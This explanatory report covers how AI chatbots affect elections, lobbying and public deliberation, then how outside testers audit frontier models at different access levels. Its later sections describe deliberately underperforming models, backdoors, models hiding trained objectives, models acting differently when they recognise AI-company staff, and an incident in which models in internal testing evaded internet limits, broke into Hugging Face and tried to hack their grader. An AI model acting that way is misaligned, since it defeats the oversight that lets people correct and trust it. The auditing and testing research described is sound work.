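Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot, and that a better model wins over an extra 3% of those voters compared with an ordinary one. The better model then raises the campaign's vote share by 0.15 percentage points. With 10 million voters, that is 15,000 people, enough to decide only a very close election.

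A campaign with a weaker model can make up for it by reaching more people. If the better model persuades 13% of the people it talks to and the ordinary one persuades 10%, a campaign using the ordinary model to reach 6.5% of voters would win over as many people as a rival using the better model to reach 5%. For most campaigns, the money to reach those extra voters would probably be worth more than early access to a better model.

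*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. It concludes that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat to democracy, because campaigns had no easy way to get large numbers of voters to talk to a chatbot. Lower costs don't help poorer campaigns catch up. If both sides pay half as much per voter, a campaign with ten times the money can still persuade ten times as many people.

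Developers of popular chatbots already have the audience that campaigns lack, but people seldom discuss elections with these chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. That share could grow as more people ask chatbots how to vote. For now, the evidence supports Simon's argument in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to have much effect on election results in the near future.

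### Lobbying and public comments

Lobbyists can get a law or rule changed by convincing a few officials, so they need a mass audience much less. AI is also better suited to their work than to short chats, because lobbying involves reading long documents, finding the clause that matters and proposing new wording with supporting evidence. Closed models' lead over open-weight ones may matter more in lobbying, since that lead is most useful in long tasks.

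The best evidence comes from American rulemaking. Before a federal agency adopts a regulation, it normally publishes a draft for anyone to comment on. The agency must respond to significant points, and a court can overturn the rule if the agency ignores them. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026, matched them to the parts of each rule that changed, and used a language model to judge whether the agency had adopted the commenter's wording. The model found that agencies had done so for about 11% of comments matched to revised provisions and 26% of those matched to added ones. Human reviewers agreed with 80% of the model's positive judgements in a sample. A well-drafted comment can end up in the law, although some of the overlap may be coincidence.

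Professional commenters make the kinds of arguments that agencies have to address. Industry groups made economic arguments in 63% of cases, and law firms made legal arguments in 67%. Individuals spread their comments over many concerns, which makes it harder for an agency to respond to them.

*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) examines 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Specific obligations in a draft, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, changed 69% of the time if at least five commenters had addressed them and 52% of the time otherwise. Within a single rulemaking, though, Fan and Yao found no clear link between the number or type of commenters and the outcome. They conclude that the inequality arises earlier, when only some groups have the resources to find and contest the right obligation.

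If they are right, cheap AI could help weaker groups a lot. Claude Fable 5 could read a 200-page rule and draft a ten-page response for a few dollars. A tenants' association that can't afford a lawyer to read the rule could at least find out which paragraph affects its members.

But a comment drafted by a model might not represent people well. Spangher and colleagues asked several models to comment on 558 sets of proposed rules and compared the output with people's actual comments. Only 18–30% of the models' claims matched one made by a real commenter. The models covered almost every provision in general terms, while people concentrated on a few and drew on evidence and experience. About 5% of GPT-5 mini's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's.

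The models also agreed with labour unions less than with most other groups. Where a model and a union addressed the same point, the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the union 26% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with unions 61% of the time and with industry 68% of the time. Other human commenters showed the same pattern, but the models agreed with unions even less, and asking them to write as a union representative did not solve the problem. A union using GPT-5 rather than Llama would therefore start with a fairer draft, but it would still need to add its own facts, such as workplace injury records.

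This test measures how closely AI comments resemble human ones, not whether agencies act on them. An unusual argument could be the one that persuades an official. Models released after GPT-5 may also write much more specific comments, but the test doesn't include them.

A legislator with few staff may accept a ready-made amendment, and a lobby with a strong model could check its draft against existing law and prepare answers to every likely objection. An exclusive model might even find loopholes that nobody else can see, much as Mythos Preview found old flaws in software. Opponents with weaker models might then miss what a clause does until it is law. There is little direct evidence for this so far. Court filings call for similar skills, and Spangher and colleagues note that AI use in them has become widespread, but this doesn't show which side benefits.

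### When cheap help stops helping

People with less education seem to use AI at least as much as others when writing consumer complaints. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards complaints to banks and other lenders. They estimate that by late 2024 AI had written or substantially changed about 18% of the text. The share was 19.9% in areas with fewer graduates and 17.4% in areas with more. But it was lower outside highly urban areas, at 10.9% compared with 18.2% within them.

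These figures describe neighbourhoods, so they cannot show that the less educated people in them were the ones using AI. Liang and colleagues also did not measure whether the complaints succeeded more often. A clearer letter could help someone who has a good case but writes poorly, and one person's refund need not come at another's expense. In lobbying, by contrast, better arguments on each side can cancel out.

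Automated writing also gives officials more to read. In 2017, a Federal Communications Commission proceeding on rules for internet providers drew about 25 million comments, many of them from organised campaigns. Some campaigns used software that swapped synonyms in a standard text, which made the copies fairly easy to spot. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) warned that a language model could write comments that are much harder to recognise as coordinated. Even a cheap model can produce a million different letters, so wider access to frontier models would not reduce the number of comments and could increase it.

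Agencies have started to use AI to sort public comments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes grouping comments by the issues they raise. Form letters would then count as a sign of how many people care about an issue, but not as separate technical evidence. This would protect agencies from being swamped, but it could hurt ordinary people. A thousand citizens who each asked the same chatbot for help in good faith might send similar comments, which the software could mistake for one campaign. A company whose lawyers add original data would not have that problem. Stricter identity checks could catch more fake comments, but would also discourage some of the people public comment is meant to include.

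## How citizens inform themselves and deliberate

Far more people vote than comment on draft regulations, and some voters now ask a chatbot about the ballot first. Unequal access to AI could affect voters in two ways. People with weaker models may get worse answers about candidates and voting rules, or worse help when they discuss politics with one another. Nearly everyone may also misjudge AI policy because they don't know what the strongest models can do.

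### Chatbots as election guides

In a poll of 2,140 American adults from late September 2026, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A larger share, two in five Americans, said they had looked up election information with AI in a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, reported in a Washington Post investigation (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). The questions differed, so the two surveys don't necessarily conflict.

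People ask chatbots about elections much more often as voting approaches. Elections and voting came up in more than 5% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day, about ten times the share in late September, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). In roughly one in 50 of the September election conversations, users asked whom or what to vote for, based on figures in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Anthropic found after the election that users were much more likely to ask for help choosing in judicial races and on ballot measures. Those contests get little news coverage, so a chatbot's answer may be most of the information a voter gets. But people also ask for advice in prominent races. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to stop a Republican from reaching the final round of a mayoral election.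 Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman.

Chatbots still make many mistakes about the basic facts of voting. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven of them, using common Google searches about 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or got a fact wrong. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

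If the 12% of adults who turn to AI for how to vote each asked one such question and didn't check the answer, about 7 in every 1,000 adults would get an answer that could mislead them. The real figure may well be lower, because many people do check and ChatGPT, which has far more users than Claude, made fewer errors. It could still matter in a close race.

Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, according to McQue's (2026) NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. If Anthropic is right about the safeguards, a civic group that builds its own voter guide on the developer interface could give out worse information than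 Anthropic's own app does.

For the Post, Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots to write a voter guide for an address in every US county. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% left out the voter's congressional district and 22% of the rest named the wrong one, so only about four in ten got it right. Schaul and Duncan traced some errors to websites that were largely AI-generated. ChatGPT placed a Georgia county in the wrong district, citing a site whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop". Amazon said it had found the cause of its errors and paused voter guides on Alexa. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to a partnership with Democracy Works, an organisation that supplies official voting information.

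Chatbots' answers about elections have probably become more accurate since 2024, when experts at a workshop rated more than half of five chatbots' answers inaccurate (Fortune, 2024). States United's *AI and Elections* also found that ChatGPT and Google's AI were becoming more accurate, though their answers were often incomplete. But the tests use different questions and standards, and in May 2026 the company Forum AI still found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026).

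### Whether paying gets a voter better answers

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how the free and paid versions of one chatbot answer the same political questions. States United tested ChatGPT's free tier because it costs nothing and is easy to access, CyberScoop reports. The Media and Journalism Research Center used only free versions in its study of eight chatbots in 15 countries. It is therefore unknown whether voters who can't pay get worse political information from chatbots than those who can.

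For simple voting questions, a stronger model may not help much. A correct answer about a registration deadline, for example, depends on whether the chatbot searches the web, which page it uses and whether that page is current. Gardner reports that the choice of chatbot made more difference than the choice of question. The worst results came from Claude, whose maker has some of the world's strongest models, though the testers may have used a smaller one. A weak model connected to official state data could easily give better answers than a strong model relying on an unofficial website. A stronger model is more likely to help with longer work, such as reading an 80-page ballot measure and checking both campaigns' claims about its cost. Such work also quickly uses up a free plan's allowance.

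Differences between languages are better documented than differences between free and paid plans. In Gardner's figures, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Stanford HAI found a similar problem when it tested six chatbots on news. Many of them answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions about the day's events correctly, but they did worst in Hindi. They also did much worse when a question contained a small false assumption. Voters can make such assumptions too, for example by asking when the polls close on Sunday in a state with no Sunday voting.

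### How AI can mediate a discussion

Citizens also inform themselves by arguing with each other. The political scientist James Fishkin holds that democracies struggle to get three things at once: equal influence, wide participation and careful discussion. An election has the first two. A citizens' assembly has equal influence and careful discussion, but usually only 50 to 200 members. AI might help more people take part by reading, sorting and summarising what everybody says, which is much of the work in a large discussion.

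The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built to help people with opposing views find common ground. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many possible group statements, for example 32.
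3. A second model predicts how each member would rank those statements, judging by what that member wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the leading statements.
5. The members rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system writes revised statements in light of the criticisms, and the members rank again. Finally they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

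The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The system uses rankings because scores are easier to manipulate. Suppose three people score statements A and B out of 10. Two people give A a 6 and B a 5, and the third gives A a 4 and B a 5, so A wins 16 to 15. If the third person exaggerates and gives A a 0 and B a 10, B wins 20 to 12. With rankings, A wins two votes to one in both cases. But rankings also ignore sincere strong feelings, so two people's mild preference outweighs a third person's deep objection.

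*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes experiments that tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in Britain in April and May 2023. The first results came out in 2024. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and the AI produced them in seconds rather than minutes. Groups were less divided after the process than before. The first statements gave minority views about their proportional weight, and the revised ones gave them somewhat more. But Sharoff notes that participants' own opinions tended to move towards the majority. That could mean the majority had better arguments, or that people gave way once they saw they were outnumbered. The groups were also small, and no real decision depended on what they agreed.

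### Wider arguments and larger groups

Other researchers have tried to add missing arguments to a discussion without steering it to agreement. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, asked 66 experts for arguments about the use of AI in healthcare. In two experiments, they put nearly 4,400 people into ten-minute chats of four or five. At three points in each chat, a language model checked which of the experts' arguments nobody had raised, and a bot introduced one at random.

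Groups with the bot mentioned between 5% and 13% more distinct arguments than groups without it. In the second experiment, the average rose from 15.4 to 17.4 when the bot appeared as a moderator. The gain is modest, since the bot had introduced up to three arguments for people to pick up. The bot did not make quiet members speak more. Participants in the second experiment also felt that the discussion represented people's views less well, perhaps because an outsider kept changing the subject. Telling people that the moderator was an AI made little difference.

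Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI could extend such discussions to tens of thousands of people. It could prompt participants to reflect before they post, group and summarise their contributions, and keep the exchange civil. Each extra participant requires more computing power but little staff time, and the price of computing for a given quality of output has fallen roughly tenfold a year. They want people to reach their own conclusions and would keep AI out of the formal decision.

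They also acknowledge that language models lean towards Western cultural values and tend to agree with whoever is using them. Minority opinions are scarce in the text that models learn from, and summaries often leave them out. If thousands of groups use the same model, the same views could go missing from all of them. Similarly, when Spangher and colleagues compared AI and human comments on proposed rules, the AI comments opposed the rules much less often.

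Whoever runs the mediator has power over the result. Participants can choose only among statements the model has written, however fair the vote, and the operator decides how to count their preferences. In an earlier system, DeepMind researchers tried one rule that weighed everyone's preferences equally and another that considered only the most dissatisfied person. Both rules are defensible, but they can produce different winners, so a town council that picked the rule after seeing the opinions could get the answer it wanted. A council that rents its mediator from a developer also depends on that company, because the model may change between meetings. With an open-weight model, the council could keep one version and let its critics test it.

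A study of 1,850 Germans, cited by Sharoff, found that people were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. An AI-run assembly could therefore lose people who distrust AI, even if it attracted more participants overall. The assembly needs their views, particularly when the subject is AI.

### Whether any of this needs a frontier model

The evidence so far suggests that AI-assisted deliberation doesn't require a frontier model. The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model far behind today's free chatbots. When its makers removed parts of the system to test what each contributed, they found that the simulated election mattered most to people's approval of the statements it wrote. Tessler and colleagues say one could build a similar system from ordinary chatbots.

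Small models can also make official language easier to follow. An EU-funded project called iDem found that more than nine in ten sentences in its sample of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying for people with intellectual disabilities, older people or migrants. The project simplifies text with an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. In one example, a sentence about "life expectancy at birth" becomes one about how long babies born in Scotland could expect to live.

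*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used similarly small models to predict which policies individual Brazilians would favour. The models did better than a rule that assumed everyone backs all the proposals of the candidate on their side of politics. Stronger models might still cope better with thousands of long contributions, or with participants who word their statements to trick the mediator. But for most towns and charities, the harder problem is finding participants and an authority that will act on their decisions.

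### What voters know about AI itself

Dahl's account of democracy also requires "enlightened understanding", meaning that citizens have a fair chance to find out which choice would serve their interests. Secrecy about AI capabilities could take that chance away on AI policy, because voters cannot judge systems they have never seen or heard described. Someone who has only used a free chatbot that gets a registration deadline wrong may reasonably conclude that AI does not threaten their job. If developers' internal models are already much better, that person may oppose rules or retraining programmes they would want if they knew this. Legislators then have less reason to act, while the developers who lobby them know what the internal models can do.

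One reply is that people don't need to use a technology to judge it. Most voters have opinions on nuclear power without having seen a reactor. News about unreleased models also reaches the public. When only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the flaws the model had found, and mathematicians published a proof by an internal model in October. Release might also be a poor way to inform people, since someone who asks the newest model for recipes doesn't learn whether it can hack a bank.

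The polls partly support this reply. In Labow's poll, 64% of adults, including majorities in both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The public had become worried without access to the strongest models. But the poll began 12 days after Amodei's essay urging developers to slow down together, so some of that worry may have come from developers' warnings.

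Voters can worry about AI without knowing which policy to support. Some may think it is moving too fast because they lost work to it or object to a data centre near their home. To decide whether the government should inspect models before a company uses them in-house, or only before it sells them, voters would need to know how capable internal models are. Without that information, they might overestimate secret models because of rumours, or just as easily underestimate them by judging from public products.

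Announcements and leaks also come when it suits the developer or the source. Mills's report on the power of Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models appeared three weeks after the midterms. The October proof had already given a strong hint to people who followed mathematics, but not to most voters. A prompt public account from someone able to check what the internal models could do would have met most of this objection without giving anyone else access to the models.

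## What outside testers can find at each level of access

An outside tester, a person or organization that tests a model but does not work for its developer, could give the public that kind of account. Its reliability depends partly on what the tester can see. Outside researchers can often see only a model's answers, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), while the developer's own staff may be able to inspect everything.

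### From answers to training data

A language model writes a reply one token at a time. To choose each token, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, transforms them in one layer after another, and computes a probability for every possible next token from the last layer. A tester with black-box access sees only the finished reply. Testers with more access may also see the probabilities, the activations or the weights. Access to training data and the developer's internal records could be given independently of access to the weights.

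A tester who sees only a model's answers can still find a dangerous ability if they get the model before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safety filters on a public version can hide what the model can do. A tester with an earlier version that has had no refusal training can ask it for help with a cyberattack and see how good the help is, while the developer can still delay the release.

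AI can now do some of this testing. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 small models that predict how stroke patients will fare. One model underestimated the risk for a particular group. GPT-6 Astra, which could only ask the models for predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. But its instructions named the kinds of problem to look for, and a script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra also reported other problems, and Liu and Yang found no sign of about 15% of the reported problems that could be checked.

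Answers are much weaker evidence that a fault is absent. If a tester sends 3,000 random requests and sees no failure, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate for such requests is below 1 in 1,000 (roughly 3 ÷ 3,000). A service that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail up to 100,000 times a day. Random requests are also nearly useless for finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. If the trigger is one phrase out of a billion, a tester who tries a million phrases has a 0.1% chance of hitting it.

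Word probabilities show how close the model came to giving a different answer. If it gives a dangerous one-word answer 1% of the time, a tester who reads only replies would need 100 tries on average to see it once, but a tester with the probabilities can see it immediately. The probabilities can also expose a developer that cheats. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer that answers a tester's query with the model's response to a different input. From the final answers alone, they could only guess which ones were fake. When the developer simply picked the most similar input with the opposite answer, the model's raw score, the number behind its answer, exposed the swap almost every time. Such inputs lie near the point where the model changes its answer, so their scores were unusually close to zero.

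A model's activations can reveal faults that its answers hide. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five language models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and a second team had to identify which ones. Reading the answers was unreliable because some honest models also behaved oddly. A detector based on activations correctly flagged one of the underperforming models but also raised false alarms, and the second team classified only one of the five models correctly.

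A tester with the weights, or with a service that allows further training, can also change the model. When the second team had this access, training on a single correct example restored the full ability of every underperforming model, including one the team had missed. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming, and the team still got only two of the five right.

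Training data can contain faults that never show up in a test of the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites audits of widely used datasets that found child-abuse material others had overlooked. A tester who has the data can also look for text planted to corrupt the model.

### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, calls for outside testers to get "appropriate" access but does not say what that means. Charnock and colleagues try to define it. They separate access to the model, information about it and time to test it, then combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before.

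| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and written reasoning, versions without refusal training, safety filters on or off | Hidden instructions to the model, sensitive topics in its training data, its safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Word probabilities, further training on the tester's own data, the filters' responses | How the developer ran its own tests, the settings the model runs with | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
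| AL3 | Full activations, freer forms of training, the filters themselves | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the results. Even AL1 gives testers much more access than paying customers, who cannot switch off the safety filters. It is also more than some official testers have had. In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, each got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, testers can find obvious weaknesses but can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones.

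The researchers matched these levels to the Code using their own interpretation, and they warn that meeting one of its standards does not guarantee compliance. They had to judge current practice from public documents, and concluded that no outside tester had tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026, but that developers could already offer AL2.

Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" for AL2, meaning partial access to the model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, uses the term for access to a deployed system's logs and instructions without the model's internals. A regulator who asks for grey-box access could therefore get either kind.

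Deeper access carries risks for the developer and the public. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design to a competitor, and a dishonest tester could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan an attack. Casper and colleagues propose extending structured access to the model's internals, with testers running their analyses on the developer's servers. The tools for this still need work, because a tester could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of harmless-looking results.

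Developers may also offer one kind of access in place of another. Charnock and colleagues think better information or deeper access can partly make up for a short test. But they doubt such swaps work in general, since a backdoor would remain hard to find from the model's answers even if the tester had all the training data. They did not measure these trade-offs.

### Trading access against queries and computing power

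Goyal and colleagues measured some of the trade-offs between access and other resources. They started with cases where they already knew the truth, such as whether a reply was a lie. They then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the truth from what a tester could see, and scored it on cases it had not trained on. They varied three resources: how much of the model the probe could read, how many queries the tester could make, and how large the probe was, which they call compute. They repeated the experiment 64 times for each combination. If a probe with less access and more queries scores as well as one with more access and fewer queries, a tester can use extra queries to make up for less access.

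To study fairness, they trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that answer yes or no, on artificial data about two groups. The probe had to estimate this gap:

fairness gap = difference between the two groups' shares of yes answers

Reading the classifier's inner layers reduced the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and going from 4 queries to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was reasonably large. The inner layers add little here because the gap between the groups depends only on the classifier's answers. A tester who counted yes answers for 50 cases in each group would typically be off by about 0.1 if the true shares of yes answers were near a half. With 5,000 cases in each group, the error would be about 0.01.

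Access mattered most for catching a developer that swaps its answers. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers and made the cheating harder to spot than in the crude version described earlier, by having the developer pick an input with the opposite answer but a similar level of confidence. The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random fake response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With final answers alone, the score stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Averaged over all budgets, the raw score added 0.08, the layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

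Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, though this includes probes trained on a single query per classifier. The simulated developer also provided real activations, but for the wrong input. The experiment did not test a developer that invented activations to fit the query, which might be harder to catch.

The lie-detection task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Each model was asked whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model followed those instructions and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table gives the largest probe's average score across the four models, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

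| What the probe can read | 100 transcripts | 560 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Word probabilities as well | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| One layer of activations as well | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Six layers of activations | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

One layer of activations gives most of the benefit, and five more layers add very little. On average, 3,000 transcripts without activations are slightly less useful than 100 transcripts with one layer of activations. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

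The amount of extra data needed to make up for less access differs greatly between models. For Mistral, a probe using word probabilities and 1,000 transcripts scored 0.86, about the same as one using a layer of activations and 100 transcripts (0.85), so ten times as much data made up for the missing layer. For Gemma, it took 30 times as much. For Qwen, even 30 times as much data gave only 0.88, against 0.98 with the layer. A rule that let developers offer more queries instead of activations could therefore work well for some models and badly for others.

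The high scores also apply only to the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With all the data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds. In one of these, the model changed its usual answer to a multiple-choice question when the user stated a harmful aim, and the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Probes that read activations tended to do slightly worse on new kinds of lie when trained on more transcripts, perhaps because they learned the details of the old kind too closely. The scores in the table are therefore not a reliable guide for a tester who does not know what kind of lie to expect.

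The study's main limitation is that two of its three tasks used tiny classifiers. Judging by their layer sizes, each had 865 parameters and took five numbers as input, so 100 queries cover far more of its behaviour than they would of a language model's. The lie-detection task used large models, but it applied a single question to ready-made transcripts, and the tester could not follow up on a suspicious reply. The study used "compute" to mean only the size of the probe, but in tests of a frontier model, much of the cost is likely to come from running the model itself on long tasks, which many academic testers cannot afford. The highest level of access was to activations, so the study did not measure what access to weights or training data would add.

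### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access, which lets testers only send requests and read the answers, is not enough for a rigorous audit. Black-box tests can show that a failure exists but cannot rule one out, and their results depend on which questions the tester thinks of. A developer that knows the questions can also correct those answers and leave the underlying flaw in place. A tester with the model's weights can calculate which small change to a request would do most to cause a failure, whereas a black-box tester has to search by trial and error.

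Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is one example. A tester can compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users, but the model might still show a bias on a question the tester didn't try. If the tester could examine the model's activations and found nothing that distinguished the two kinds of user, that would be much stronger evidence that the model does not pander to either. However, the tester might have missed the distinction because the detector was poor.

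An auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 supports their case. The researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data found it, while the team with only API access did not. But only one team had only API access, so its failure may partly reflect its members or methods. The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more.

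A larger experiment suggests the opposite. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best black-box tool raised this to 58%, and no tool that used the model's internals did as well.

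With the winning tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, and the tested model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Ordinary chat apps do not allow this, so a black-box tester may need a better interface more than access to the model's internals. A similar tool exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the tools that read or altered activations had helped to find this behavior.

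Part of the reason may be that the investigator used its tools badly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes had the right evidence from a model's internals and still failed to guess the behaviour. A stronger investigator or a human expert might get more from the same access. The results also depended on how the researchers trained the hidden behaviour. When a model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confession, tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. With stronger training against confession, those tools made the investigator slightly worse than with chat alone.

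These newer results qualify the 2024 claim but do not overturn it. Outside testers can measure a fairness gap well from a model's answers if they can send enough queries, and good black-box tools can find some hidden behaviours better than current methods for reading a model's internals. But final answers gave no sign of a carefully swapped response, and neither answers nor activations reliably identified the deliberately underperforming models. The access a tester needs therefore depends on the suspected fault and on whether the developer might be cheating.

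Cen and Alur argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Black-box access lets testers see how the system behaves in practice, works for any kind of model and exposes fewer of the developer's secrets than deeper access would. They left open when a tester should get more access.

For the hardest models in AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Testers of a new frontier model cannot know in advance whether it resembles those models or the easier ones. Finding no hidden objective is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't have one, even if the testers had access to its activations.

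## The terms on which outside testers are let in

Only the developer can give an outside tester access to an internal model, its activations or the company's own records. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began hosting embedded evaluators, outside testers who work temporarily inside a developer's offices and systems. The companies and the evaluators have since argued about what the evaluators may see and publish.

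### Open and invited testing

In open testing, anyone can try a released model and publish what they find. The journalists and nonprofits who checked chatbots' election answers did not need a developer's permission, and no developer could edit their results. Open testing also benefits from numbers. If n testers work independently and each has a probability p of finding a fault, then:

chance that at least one finds it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

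If a hundred testers each had an independent 2% chance of finding a fault, at least one would find it 87% of the time. The real figure would be lower, since testers copy each other's methods. If the fault exists only in an internal model, or in how the company monitors that model, outside testers have no chance of finding it, however many of them look.

An invited tester can look for such faults, but the model may behave better for them than for other users. In August, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that frontier models adapt their behaviour to the user's apparent identity. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models answered employees of AI companies more cautiously and reasoned at greater length. The effects were small on average. But newer models no longer show in their written reasoning that they have recognised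 someone, so an evaluator working inside OpenAI could not easily tell whether the model was treating them as staff.

### Why testers moved into the offices

Invited testing used to mean trying out a nearly finished model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes inviting experts to check the company's claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Most such testers used the model through an API and never saw the systems around it, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

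That gap proved serious in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models in internal testing got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that no test of the final model could have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the timing is hard to dispute.

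OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the breach in July and August. Their staff worked at OpenAI for six days. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Even so, Amodei drew on METR's report when he described the swarm, and he gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down.

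METR had already tried a smaller exercise at Anthropic in March. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This suggests that an outsider could fairly quickly find things Anthropic's own staff had missed.

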